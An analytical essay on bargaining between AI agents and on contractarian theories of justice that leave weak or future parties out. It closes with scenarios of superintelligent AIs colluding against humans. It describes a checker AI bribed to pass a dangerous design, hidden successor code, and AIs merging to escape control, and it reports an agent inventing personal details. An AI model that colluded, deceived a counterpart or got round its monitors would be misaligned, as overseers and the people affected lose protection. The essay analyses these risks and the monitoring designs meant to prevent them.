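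The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in a market with more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

Nobody could step in when an agent made a mistake. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee's agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. An agent that invents such details can mislead the other side in its user's name.

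### The price of a weaker agent

Anthropic also compared models without telling the participants. It ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at that point. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees honoured only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, and they learned this after filling in a survey.

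Users were assigned models at random, so better bargainers could not have chosen the better agent. The table compares how Opus users and Haiku users fared. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
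| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

A gap of about $2.50 is about a fifth of the median price in the experiment ($12) and an eighth of the average ($20.05). The two advantages add up when unequal agents meet, so an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer can expect about $5.13 more for the same item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. In the most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

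These estimates are less certain than random assignment would normally make them. Models were assigned to users at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic warns that the price gaps may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Simple averages exaggerate the gap further. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The estimated gap for the same item is less than half that, because the two averages cover different goods.

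The lower price for the bike moved money from one user to another but left total value unchanged. Missed deals are worse. If a lamp is worth 5 to its owner and 20 to a colleague, a sale at any price between those figures creates a total gain of 15. If the owner's agent fails to close the sale, both people lose out, even though the colleague has the better agent.

The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. These averages are weak evidence that the deals were fair, since deals that looked unfair to buyers could cancel out those that looked unfair to sellers.

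Other answers suggest the same, though. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance would often produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. But a user outside an experiment sees only one set of results, not the four that participants compared, and so has even less chance of noticing a bad deal.

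Requiring the user's approval for each deal would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but probably not the sale of the bike for $38, because an owner who does not know that a better agent would have got $65 has little reason to object. Users who cannot tell that their agent is weak also have no reason to replace it, so competition between developers may do little to narrow the gap between weak and strong agents.

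Telling an agent to drive a hard bargain also helped little. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who did so did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions to their agents do affect the results.

Project Deal recorded deals and prices and surveyed the people whose agents made the deals, but it collected no data on outsiders. Sales of second-hand lamps and ping-pong balls probably affect few others, but a household might miss a shared item that one member's agent sold. The study cannot show whether a stronger agent would be more or less careful than a weaker one with people who have no agent in the market.

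### Efficient deals that divide the gains badly

Uneven deals are common even when copies of one model bargain with each other, as they do in AgenticPay, the set of 160 bargaining tasks introduced in *From Chats to Markets*. The tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length, and neither knows how much weight the other gives each term.

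Terms other than price determine how much the two sides gain together, while the price only divides that gain. Suppose a landlord and a tenant would gain 40 between them from a short lease. A long lease would bring the landlord 100 more and cost the tenant 40, raising their total gain to 100. With a short lease and an even split, each gets 20. With a long lease, the rent might leave the landlord with 90 and the tenant with 10. Only the long lease is efficient, but at that rent the tenant does better with the short one. She would share in the gain from the longer lease only if the rent were lower.

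Many of the efficient deals in AgenticPay were lopsided. Only about 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's efficient deals met the study's test for fairness, compared with about 56% of GPT-5.4's. For every model tested, fewer than 9% of agreements were both efficient and fair.

The next table gives the averages for all five models. A task counts as zero if the agents made no deal or made one that left either side worse off than no deal would have. The last column divides the worse-off side's gain by the two sides' combined gain, so an even split gives 50%.

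| Model | Share of possible gain reached | Share of possible gain that went to the worse-off side | Worse-off side's part of what the two reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 14.8% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 12.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 11.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% | 8.3% | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 29% | 8.5% | 29% |

Gemini's pairs reached nearly twice as much of the possible gain as InternVL's. In both cases, the worse-off side got a little over a quarter of what its pair gained, which was 14.8% of the possible gain with Gemini and 8.5% with InternVL.

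A user who is away also relies on her agent to check the terms of a deal. The researchers tested this with a scripted buyer that offered the full asking price but included an extreme clause in its message, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent frozen for life. The sellers, which ran on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, consistently refused. This small test covered only clauses that would hurt the agent's own user. AgenticPay's scores count only the buyer and the seller, so an agent would lose no points by accepting a lease that harmed the neighbours.

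### Why one agent gets the larger share

Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic, so its results may not show that the user with the more capable model always comes out ahead. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated talks between a supplier and a buyer who resells the goods. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

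Among OpenAI's models, the results matched Project Deal. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint profit, and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%, and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9%.

The pattern did not hold between companies. The table shows the share of the joint profit that each company's strongest model in the study won for its own side.

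| Model | As buyer from a copy of itself | As buyer from the other two | As seller to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did very well when it bought from a copy of itself, but the copy was a very weak seller. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini-3-Pro, it kept only 21% of the profit. A firm that chose it as a seller because of its general ability would have made a costly mistake. Liang and Xu do not know which part of the companies' training causes these differences, and they expect the results for particular models to change as the companies update them.

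The largest influence they found was patience, which they set as a number in each agent's instructions. This number works like δ in the cartel example, so an agent with a low number puts little value on profit in later rounds. The less patient side loses more by refusing an offer, so it has to accept worse terms. In talks between copies of the same model, buyers got 70.9% of the profit when their number was 0.9 and the sellers' was 0.4, and 40.2% when the numbers were reversed. In theory, buyers would have received about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second if both sides were perfectly rational, so the models divided the gains more evenly than predicted.

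In Liang and Xu's breakdown, patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer together explained about 15% of the variation in shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. The other 85% or so of the variation came from something else, such as the choice of company or chance.

A user can change an agent's patience for free, unlike the quality of its model. A round of talks between agents takes seconds, so an agent can bargain as if waiting hardly mattered, even when its user needs the goods by Friday. Liang and Xu found that the best patience setting depends on the model and on whether it buys or sells. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts can afford to test settings, while a private user may not know that the setting exists. The instruction to bargain hard may have done so little in Project Deal because it set the agent's tone, whereas Liang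 and Xu gave each agent exact figures for how much both sides would lose from a delay.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI agents may serve people unequally: whether they have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Every participant in Project Deal had exactly one agent, so only quality varied. The number of agents could matter as much. A landlord with a thousand agents could negotiate with every applicant in a city, while a tenant with one agent might talk to a handful of landlords.

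The same paper argues that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act as delegates and compete directly with one another. A person with a poor agent may learn of a bad offer only after the agent has accepted it, whereas with a poor spreadsheet she could still turn the offer down herself.

One proposed remedy is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes this idea and proposals to guarantee everyone a basic agent, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Liang and Xu's results give a reason to doubt that matching by ability would be enough. A rule based on general ability might well have paired Gemini-3-Pro with Qwen3-Max, since each was its company's strongest model in the study, and Gemini-3-Pro would have taken 79% of the profit as the buyer.

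*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities people already face. It argues that agents could do much to reduce the great power online platforms now have over their users. Even a mediocre agent might serve a shopper better than a platform that decides which offers she sees.

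## Why theories of justice as a bargain give little to the weak and the unborn

Some philosophers, called contractarians, hold that justice is a kind of bargain, a set of rules that people have reason to accept because each person does better when everyone follows them. On this view, people who have nothing to offer may have no claim of justice, though most people would call it unjust for negotiators to profit by harming someone who has no say.

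### Hume's defenceless creatures

Later contractarians built on the Scottish philosopher David Hume's account of when justice is useful, though Hume himself did not think that justice began with a contract. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that the rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property, owe all their force to their usefulness. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would bother to divide goods into property. After a shipwreck, people may take whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. In ordinary life, both goods and generosity are limited, so people gain by respecting one another's possessions.

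Hume then imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, because only compassion would stop humans from taking whatever they liked.

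Hume imagined creatures that can reason but are too weak to resist us, and held that we would owe them humane treatment but not justice. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He also wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves just as superior to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. On his account, if the Europeans had been right about their superiority, one could still call them cruel but not unjust.

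Hume still regarded kindness to the creatures as an obligation, but they could not claim it as a right or enforce it.

### Gauthier's bargain and where it starts

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He imagined people who pursue their own aims and don't care about one another, and asked what limits on their behaviour they would agree to. Someone who breaks agreements whenever he would gain from it will lose partners if others can tell what he is like. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements with others disposed to do the same.

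This reason for restraint applies only to people one can expect to benefit from. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities therefore fall outside what he called "a morality tied to mutuality". They are excluded because the others would gain nothing by agreeing with them, not because they cannot speak or sign. As Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, the agreement is purely hypothetical, so a theorist could ask what a baby would accept.

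The result of a bargain also depends on where it starts. If people could begin with whatever they had managed to seize, the strong would rob others before negotiating. Gauthier therefore rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would have if everyone acted without any agreement. He also rejected the game theorist John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what each side would have if both carried out their threats.

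Gauthier instead ruled out bettering oneself by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso, after John Locke's rule that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier judges whether one person has made another worse off by comparing the other's situation with what they could have expected in the first person's absence.

As Lehning (1990) stresses in *Right Constraints?*, the proviso forbids worsening someone's situation but does not require anyone to improve it, so a rich man who walks past a starving one does not breach it. It also lets people worsen the situation of others when they could not otherwise avoid worsening their own. Suppose a village dumps its waste in a river and kills the fish that people downstream depend on. If nobody lived downstream, the village could dump for free, so stopping would leave it worse off than it would be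 without its downstream neighbours. Gauthier asks it to bear the cost of stopping only if the two groups go on to trade or cooperate.

### The most that a weak party can get

A division is in the core if no subgroup could do better by leaving, so a weak party can demand little. Suppose two strong parties can make 100 together without a third, all three can make 110, and no other group can make anything. The strong pair will accept only a division that gives them at least 100 between them, so the third party can get at most 10, or nothing if all three can make only 100.

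| Strong party | Strong party | Weak party | Pareto efficient for the three? | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 45 | 45 | 20 | Yes | No, because the strong pair could leave and make 100 |
| 36⅔ | 36⅔ | 36⅔ | Yes | No, for the same reason |

Every row shares out the whole 110, so efficiency doesn't favour any row over another. If the third party adds nothing and the strong pair split 100 between them, leaving him with nothing is also efficient. This is true even if he needs 5 to survive, because giving it to him would make at least one of the pair worse off.

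A party who adds 10 can claim those 10 in the core only if nobody else could take his place. The core therefore can't always be defended by saying that a party who receives what he adds has no complaint. Suppose either of two weak parties could do the work that adds 10, but there is work for only one. The strong pair can make the full 110 with either one and without the other, so neither gets anything in the core, even though the job is still worth 10 and each is as capable as before.

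Gauthier proposed that each person should concede about the same proportion of the most he could claim, instead of using the core to divide the gains. But he also limited each claim to the gains that the person helps to create, because the others would rather exclude someone who asked for more, so a person who adds nothing still gets nothing.

The proviso can make a large difference to someone who starts with something of his own. Suppose the weak party grows a crop worth 20 on his own, the strong pair still make 100, and all three could make 130 by working together. If the strong pair may seize the crop, they have 120 without his cooperation, so he can get at most 10. If the proviso protects his crop, he gets at least 20 and at most 30.

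The strong pair would get at most 110 if they respected the proviso, so they need a reason to give up the 120 they could take by force. Gauthier's reason is that agreements built on earlier exploitation tend to be unstable, because they depend on ideologies, historical accidents or differences in technology. This is a good reason when the people who were robbed may one day be strong enough to challenge the agreement. Hume's creatures will never be that strong, so the proviso is hardest to justify to the strong in the cases where the weak need it most.

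### Who counts as a contributor

Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, explains why exclusion is especially awkward for theories based on agreement. These theories appeal partly because they protect each individual from being sacrificed for a greater total, a sacrifice that utilitarians may allow. A theory that protects only people who are useful to others loses much of this advantage.

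In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum pressed the objection on behalf of people with disabilities, people in poor countries and animals. She argued that social contract theorists confuse who draws up the principles of justice with whom those principles are for. A person with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to negotiate and still have claims of justice. Nussbaum starts from a list of capabilities, such as health, affection and play, and holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. On this view, the third party in the example would have the same claim whether he added 10 or nothing.

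A contractarian will ask why the strong should comply. Nussbaum answers that people want to live with others on just terms and do not cooperate only for gain. That may be true of most people, but it does not give a purely selfish person a reason to comply, as Gauthier aimed to do.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist whom Gauthier criticised) attacked the idea of a contributor itself. His 1990 article contrasted justice as reciprocity, which gives claims only to people who can contribute, with "subject-centred" justice, which gives people claims because of what they are or need. How much someone can contribute depends on how others have organised the work. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes his objection that justice as reciprocity gives no way to consider whether the framework for cooperation was chosen justly, although that choice determines who counts as a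 contributor.

Suppose two people can choose between a workshop with stairs and one without. With stairs, they produce 100, and a colleague who uses a wheelchair can add nothing. Without stairs, they would produce 90 on their own and 98 with him. They choose the stairs. Under justice as reciprocity, he then has no claim because he adds nothing, though he could have claimed up to 8 in the other building. The theory determines what he is due once the building exists, but not whether the pair owed him a say in its design.

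Some philosophers try to keep reciprocity without excluding anyone. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* argues that the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals, and that this requires reasonable assurance that those who can reciprocate will. People who cannot reciprocate need not lose their claims under this condition. Cook thinks it would be a mistake to give less capable people a lesser status, and would base membership on the capacity to share goals. Children and many people with disabilities have that capacity, but someone who will be born in two hundred years cannot yet share a goal with anyone.

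### A chain of generations

Future people are in a weaker position than Hume's creatures, who at least lived alongside those who ruled them. They cannot offer anything, refuse anything or threaten anyone. *A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that the usual idea of cooperation does not seem to apply between generations, and that the problem is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players gain if both cooperate. But if every generation saves, a generation that dies before the benefits of its own saving arrive gains only if an earlier one saved for it.

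Gauthier replied that generations overlap, so young people cooperate with older ones and will later need the cooperation of people younger than themselves. In an example from Arrhenius's *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999), your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000. Your daughter knows this, so unless you set the money aside for him, she will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If care would otherwise cost you more than £10,000, you gain by providing for the nephew, even if you die before he is born.

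Joseph Heath turned this reply into a repeated game, which Arrhenius simplified. Four people are alive at any time. Each lives through four periods of twenty years, and in every period one person dies and another is born. If x people cooperate, each of them gets 2x and everyone else gets 2x + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody cooperates. The oldest person never cooperates, because nobody can punish her later. The other three cooperate because all cooperation would end if one of them stopped. In every period they get 6 each and the oldest gets 9, so each person gets 27 over a lifetime.

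Suppose the people in the first period can use a fertiliser that raises their returns from 2x to 3x but ruins the soil from the fifth period on. Heath argued that they would not use it. If they did, nobody could gain by cooperating in the fifth period, so people in the fourth would have no future cooperation to lose and would stop cooperating too. The same reasoning applies to the third period, the second and the first, so everyone would end up with 3.

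Arrhenius doubts this way of reasoning backwards from the end, which leads to paradoxes in other cases. But even if it is sound, it rules out only permanent damage. If the soil recovers in the sixth period, the younger people in the fourth and fifth periods still have something to look forward to, so cooperation survives the bad years. With his payoffs, lifetime totals from the first period on are:

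| | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four people alive in the first period | 72 | 82 | +10 |
| The next four people born | 108 | 90 | −18 |
| Each person born after that | 27 | 27 | 0 |

If the same people are born either way, both choices are Pareto efficient, because giving up the fertiliser would make the first four people worse off by 10. The chain of cooperation doesn't stop the first four from using it either, since the later people would only hurt themselves by refusing to cooperate.

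Earlier people can also change what later people would get without cooperating (their disagreement point). In another of Arrhenius's cases, the fertiliser permanently lowers the payoff without cooperation from 3 to 0 and the payoff with cooperation to 1. Later people will cooperate for 1 because the alternative is 0, although they would have had 3 on undamaged land without cooperating.

Heath accepts that his game leaves several outcomes possible, and proposes choosing among them by imagining a bargain in which earlier and later generations share the gains roughly equally. Arrhenius objects that self-interest gives earlier people no reason to honour an imaginary bargain, and that if the bargain alone settles how the gains are shared, the game is unnecessary.

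*Why we need future generations* defends the view that reciprocity can hold directly between generations. One possible ground is Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that humanity would die out soon after them. Present people would then get something valuable from future people, the meaning of their projects. But future people cannot withhold this benefit, so it gives them no bargaining power, and it seems to require only that they exist, not that they live well.

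### Choices that decide who will be born

The fertiliser example assumes that the same people are born whatever the first generation does. Derek Parfit questioned that assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Over a few centuries, the effects spread until nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

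Suppose a society can conserve its resources or use them up, and the same number of people will live later either way. The figures show how well each person's life goes, and every life is worth living.

| Policy | Each person alive now | Each person alive in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10 | 8 |
| Deplete | 12 | 3 (different people) |

Someone who lives at 3 after depletion cannot say that conservation would have been better for her, because under conservation she would never have been born. The people who would have lived at 8 cannot complain either, since they never exist. Depletion therefore makes everyone alive now better off and nobody worse off. If the same people were born either way, depletion would harm them, and both policies would be Pareto efficient. When different people are born under each policy, a rule that counts only losses to people who exist ranks depletion above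 conservation.

A requirement that a deal leave nobody worse off, including people who are not party to it, would therefore permit depletion. Gauthier's proviso has the same problem, because it compares a person's situation with what she could have expected without the people who affected her, and she would not exist without her ancestors. The proviso still protects children who are already alive, since their existence no longer depends on the choice, but it protects almost nobody in the distant future.

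Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if the people are different. This condemns depletion, because a quality of life of 3 is lower than one of 8. But it gives up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for a particular person, so no individual has a complaint to bring to a bargain. It also doesn't cover policies that change how many people live, which raise problems of their own.

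Another response is that people harm someone if they cause her to live below a decent minimum, whatever the alternative would have been. If the minimum is 5, each person who lives at 3 has a complaint. This keeps the idea of individual claims, but it gives no reason to prefer a future in which people live at 8 to one in which different people live at 5.

The choice of participants is also a problem for theories, such as John Rawls's, that look for principles everyone could accept on the basis of shared beliefs. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that such theories must specify whose shared beliefs count, as well as who receives justice and who must provide it. If only the beliefs of people alive now count, the unborn must live under principles drawn from other people's beliefs.

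### Negotiators who care

One reply is that real negotiators are less selfish than Gauthier's. Parents care about their children, and many people care about animals and strangers. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing the principles care about their immediate descendants and would therefore agree to save for them. He later dropped this assumption and had them choose the rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) argues that contractarians can give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. For example, people who care about animals could insist on such treatment as a term of their agreement.

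Concern of this kind protects an absent party only to the extent that someone present cares. Suppose Ann and Ben can sign either a deal that gives each of them 10 and leaves an absent person 30 worse off, or a harmless deal that gives each of them 8. If Ann counts each unit of the absent person's loss as a tenth of a unit of her own, the harmful deal is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to her, so she prefers the harmless one. If she counts it as a twentieth, the harmful deal is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 to her and she would sign it, although his loss is the same.

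Even a negotiator who cares enough to object may accept payment to stop objecting. Ben does not care about the absent person and gains 2 from the harmful deal. If he gives Ann 1.5 of his 10, the deal is worth 8.5 to each of them, and both prefer it to the harmless one. The absent person still loses 30, and the compensation goes to Ann. Ann and Ben will choose the harmless deal only if their combined concern for the absent person's loss outweighs the 4 that they gain together from the harmful one, as it would if Ben cared as much as Ann.

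People nobody cares about get no protection, and people others dislike may do worse. If Ann enjoyed the absent person's loss as much as she minded it before, the harmful deal would be worth 13 to her. Gauthier avoided this by assuming that bargainers take no interest in one another, but that assumption also removes the sympathy that might have protected the weak.

Concern also fades over generations. If each parent gives a child's welfare, including the child's concern for the next generation, half the weight of her own, then a grandchild counts for a quarter and a descendant ten generations on for 1/1,024. A loss of 1,000 to that descendant matters slightly less to the parent than a loss of 1 to herself. This pattern is consistent with experiments in which groups left a shared pool intact for the next group only when most members already wanted to.

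The economist Weikard describes a dilemma for contractarians. If they assume little about people's motives, their theory violates basic moral intuitions, but if they assume more, they seem to undermine the coherence of their approach. For example, a theorist who gives negotiators just enough concern for future people to protect them has already decided how much those people should count, and the bargain only repeats that decision.

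## Agreements among superintelligent AIs that leave humans out

Hume imagined creatures that could reason but were too weak to make anyone regret mistreating them. Humans could end up in their position if companies build superintelligent AIs, systems that far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. One hope is that several such AIs with different goals would compete, and people could stay safe by playing them off against one another. A common reply is that the AIs would have more to gain from a deal among themselves.

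### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of that reply in 2022, in an essay now available in edited form as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks that the AIs would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". The argument runs as follows:

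- The AIs can trust one another, because they can work out from one another's code who will keep a promise.
- Humans cannot join such a deal, because they cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.
- Humans add too little for the AIs to make an effort to include them.

People use courts, reputations and deposits to stop one another from breaking deals. AIs could have another way, because a program's code determines what it will do. An AI could adopt the rule of keeping a deal only if the other AI's code shows that it will do the same. An AI that would cheat then gets no deal, so it gains nothing by cheating. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences might not need to see the exact code, since they could reason about what it probably is.

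His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines and a second AI that checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Their human supervisors expect the checker to report a dangerous design, since it gains nothing from staples. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has good reason to accept. Even if the plan had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the checker's expected share would be a twentieth of the universe, far more than humans would offer for an honest report.

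Yudkowsky offers a simpler version for readers who doubt that such commitments are possible. The designer hides the code of a new superintelligence inside its design, where humans would not notice it. The checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

Humans can't make a comparable offer. They have no code to show, and they can't tell from an AI's code whether it will keep an agreement. If they could tell, they would hardly need rival AIs, because they could find one trustworthy AI and deal with it alone.

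Humans may still be able to trade with the AIs without being able to read their code, so the argument also depends on how much humans have to offer. If the twenty AIs can make 100 by themselves and 100.1 with human help, humans get at most 0.1 in any core allocation.

Whether AIs could verify one another is uncertain. Today's systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to translate into a list of goals, and another AI might not manage it either. An AI could also show one program and run another. Two AIs that fully knew each other's code could still make incompatible demands. AIs of roughly human ability probably could not form a coalition that excludes humans. That would leave humans some time to bargain with them, but nobody knows how long or what humans could secure.

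### The same result without reading code

A more ordinary version of the argument doesn't depend on inspecting code. A village might sit on land with ore that two rival industrial countries want. The village leader knows where the ore is and offers to guide one country's engineers in return for protection. The countries dislike each other much more than they dislike the village, so the plan seems sound.

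But the leader gets an audience once a month, while the two countries' envoys meet every day. One envoy mentions the offer, hoping to win a concession on another matter. The other envoy proposes something better, such as a border that gives each country half of the ore. By the time the leader returns, the two countries have a deal. They only had to negotiate more often with each other than with the village, and didn't need to like or fully trust each other. Superintelligent AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a human read one.

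History only partly supports the idea that powerful parties will join forces against weaker ones. Colonial powers often fought one another, and the peoples whose land they wanted fought on both sides. Some of those peoples got much better terms than others by choosing their allies well. But their leverage depended on the rivalry. When Britain took over most of France's territory in eastern North America in 1763, many Native nations no longer had a second power to turn to.

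### What humans lose when two rivals become one

Losing a rival can have a large effect even if the AIs obey the law. Suppose humans own a piece of land, and either of two AIs could use it to make something worth 100. The AIs can make nothing without the land, and the humans can make nothing without an AI.

If the AIs compete, the humans get everything. When one AI offers 60, the other would rather offer 70 than lose the land, and the bidding continues until almost nothing is left for the winner. In the core, too, neither AI can keep anything. If one AI kept 10, the humans and the other AI would have 90 between them, but they could make 100 without it.

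Now suppose the AIs agree to bargain as one and share the proceeds. The humans have nobody else to sell to, and every split of the 100 is in the core. If both sides are equally patient and get nothing without a deal, they typically split it evenly, with 50 for the humans and 25 for each AI.

| | Humans | Both AIs together | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs compete | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AIs bargain as one | 50 | 50 | 100 |
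| AIs bargain as one, but humans could make 30 alone | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| AIs bargain as one and could seize the land, destroying 20 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In the third row, the humans would get 30 without a deal, so the two sides split only the remaining 70. In the fourth row, the AIs could take 80 by force, so the two sides split only the 20 that a seizure would destroy. Every row is Pareto efficient for the three parties and has the same total value, so a test that measured only efficiency would miss the AIs' pact. The humans could also get less than an even split if they were less patient than the AIs.

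The pact works like the sellers' cartels, except that its members are buyers. It has the same weakness, because any member could gain by outbidding the others. As long as the AIs respect property, one equally capable holdout is enough to protect the humans. If nineteen of twenty AIs join the pact and the other stays out, the bidding resumes and the humans get 100 again.

### Merging instead of trading

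That weakness disappears if the AIs become a single agent. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the larger firm has to keep its managers and employees working towards its goals instead of their own. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both of them.

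The new AI might, for example, give equal weight to paperclips and staples. The two AIs would still have to agree on the weights, just as they would otherwise have to agree on shares. Either might also try to secretly bias the design toward its own goal while they build it. But they would have to solve these problems only once, because afterwards there would be no separate parties who could cheat each other.

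Dai later drew two conclusions from this idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. One concerns an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country for their retirement. Retired people have little work to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson hoped that if robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. They could then drop the laws that protect human property without risking their own peace.

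He also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could not easily merge with one that does not. If merging is a big advantage, the controllable AI would be at a disadvantage, and its developer would have a reason to give up control.

All of this depends on how easily AIs can merge, which current AIs can't do. The ability might develop gradually, so governments might see smaller combinations first and have time to respond. But gradual development does not make the end point any less likely.

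### Designing AIs that do not collude

Some researchers think people could prevent such coalitions through how they design and use AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed relying on many specialised AI services instead of a few agents with broad goals of their own. He later argued in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder when there are many AIs with different training and opposed tasks, when they can exchange little information, and when they keep no memory between jobs.

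In the arrangement he favours, some AIs propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. Humans, advised by AIs, choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in steps, and other systems monitor the work. He thinks this can work even if no single AI is trustworthy, because any critic might expose a bad plan.

Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of exposing a plot. Twenty critics acting independently would have about an 88% chance of exposing it, but twenty copies of one model that all act alike would still have only a 10% chance. This is why Drexler stresses diversity, and why the tendency of agents on the same model to act alike matters beyond price-fixing.

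Yudkowsky's checker takes the bribe because it wants paperclips in the distant future and understands enough about its situation to expect a deal. An AI that only answers the question it is given would have no use for a bribe of half the universe. Yudkowsky and Drexler therefore disagree less about what agents with long-term goals would do than about whether people need to build such agents. Drexler claims only that collusion is not inevitable, and a few workable designs would be enough to show that.

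Getting everyone to use those designs is harder. An agent is often more convenient when it has a long memory, wide access to information and freedom to contact other agents. A firm that gives up these advantages bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Incidents in 2026 in which groups of cooperating AI agents harmed outsiders suggest that developers do not always take enough care, even with systems far weaker than Yudkowsky's superintelligences.

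### AIs that might side with humans

Some superintelligent AIs might partly share human values, since human companies train them, largely on human writing. Optimists suggest that these AIs would be natural allies and would work together to protect humans, much as democracies joined forces against the Axis in the Second World War. The other AIs might then form their own coalition, but it would be based on convenience rather than shared values.

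The arithmetic of coalitions does not require that humans be the ones left out. Suppose there are three parties, humans and two AIs, and any two can overpower the third and take everything, which is worth 100. If the AIs plan to take 50 each, the humans can offer the first AI 60 to change sides. The second AI can then offer it 70 to stay, and so on. No division is in the core, because the party left out can always offer one of the others more than it is getting.

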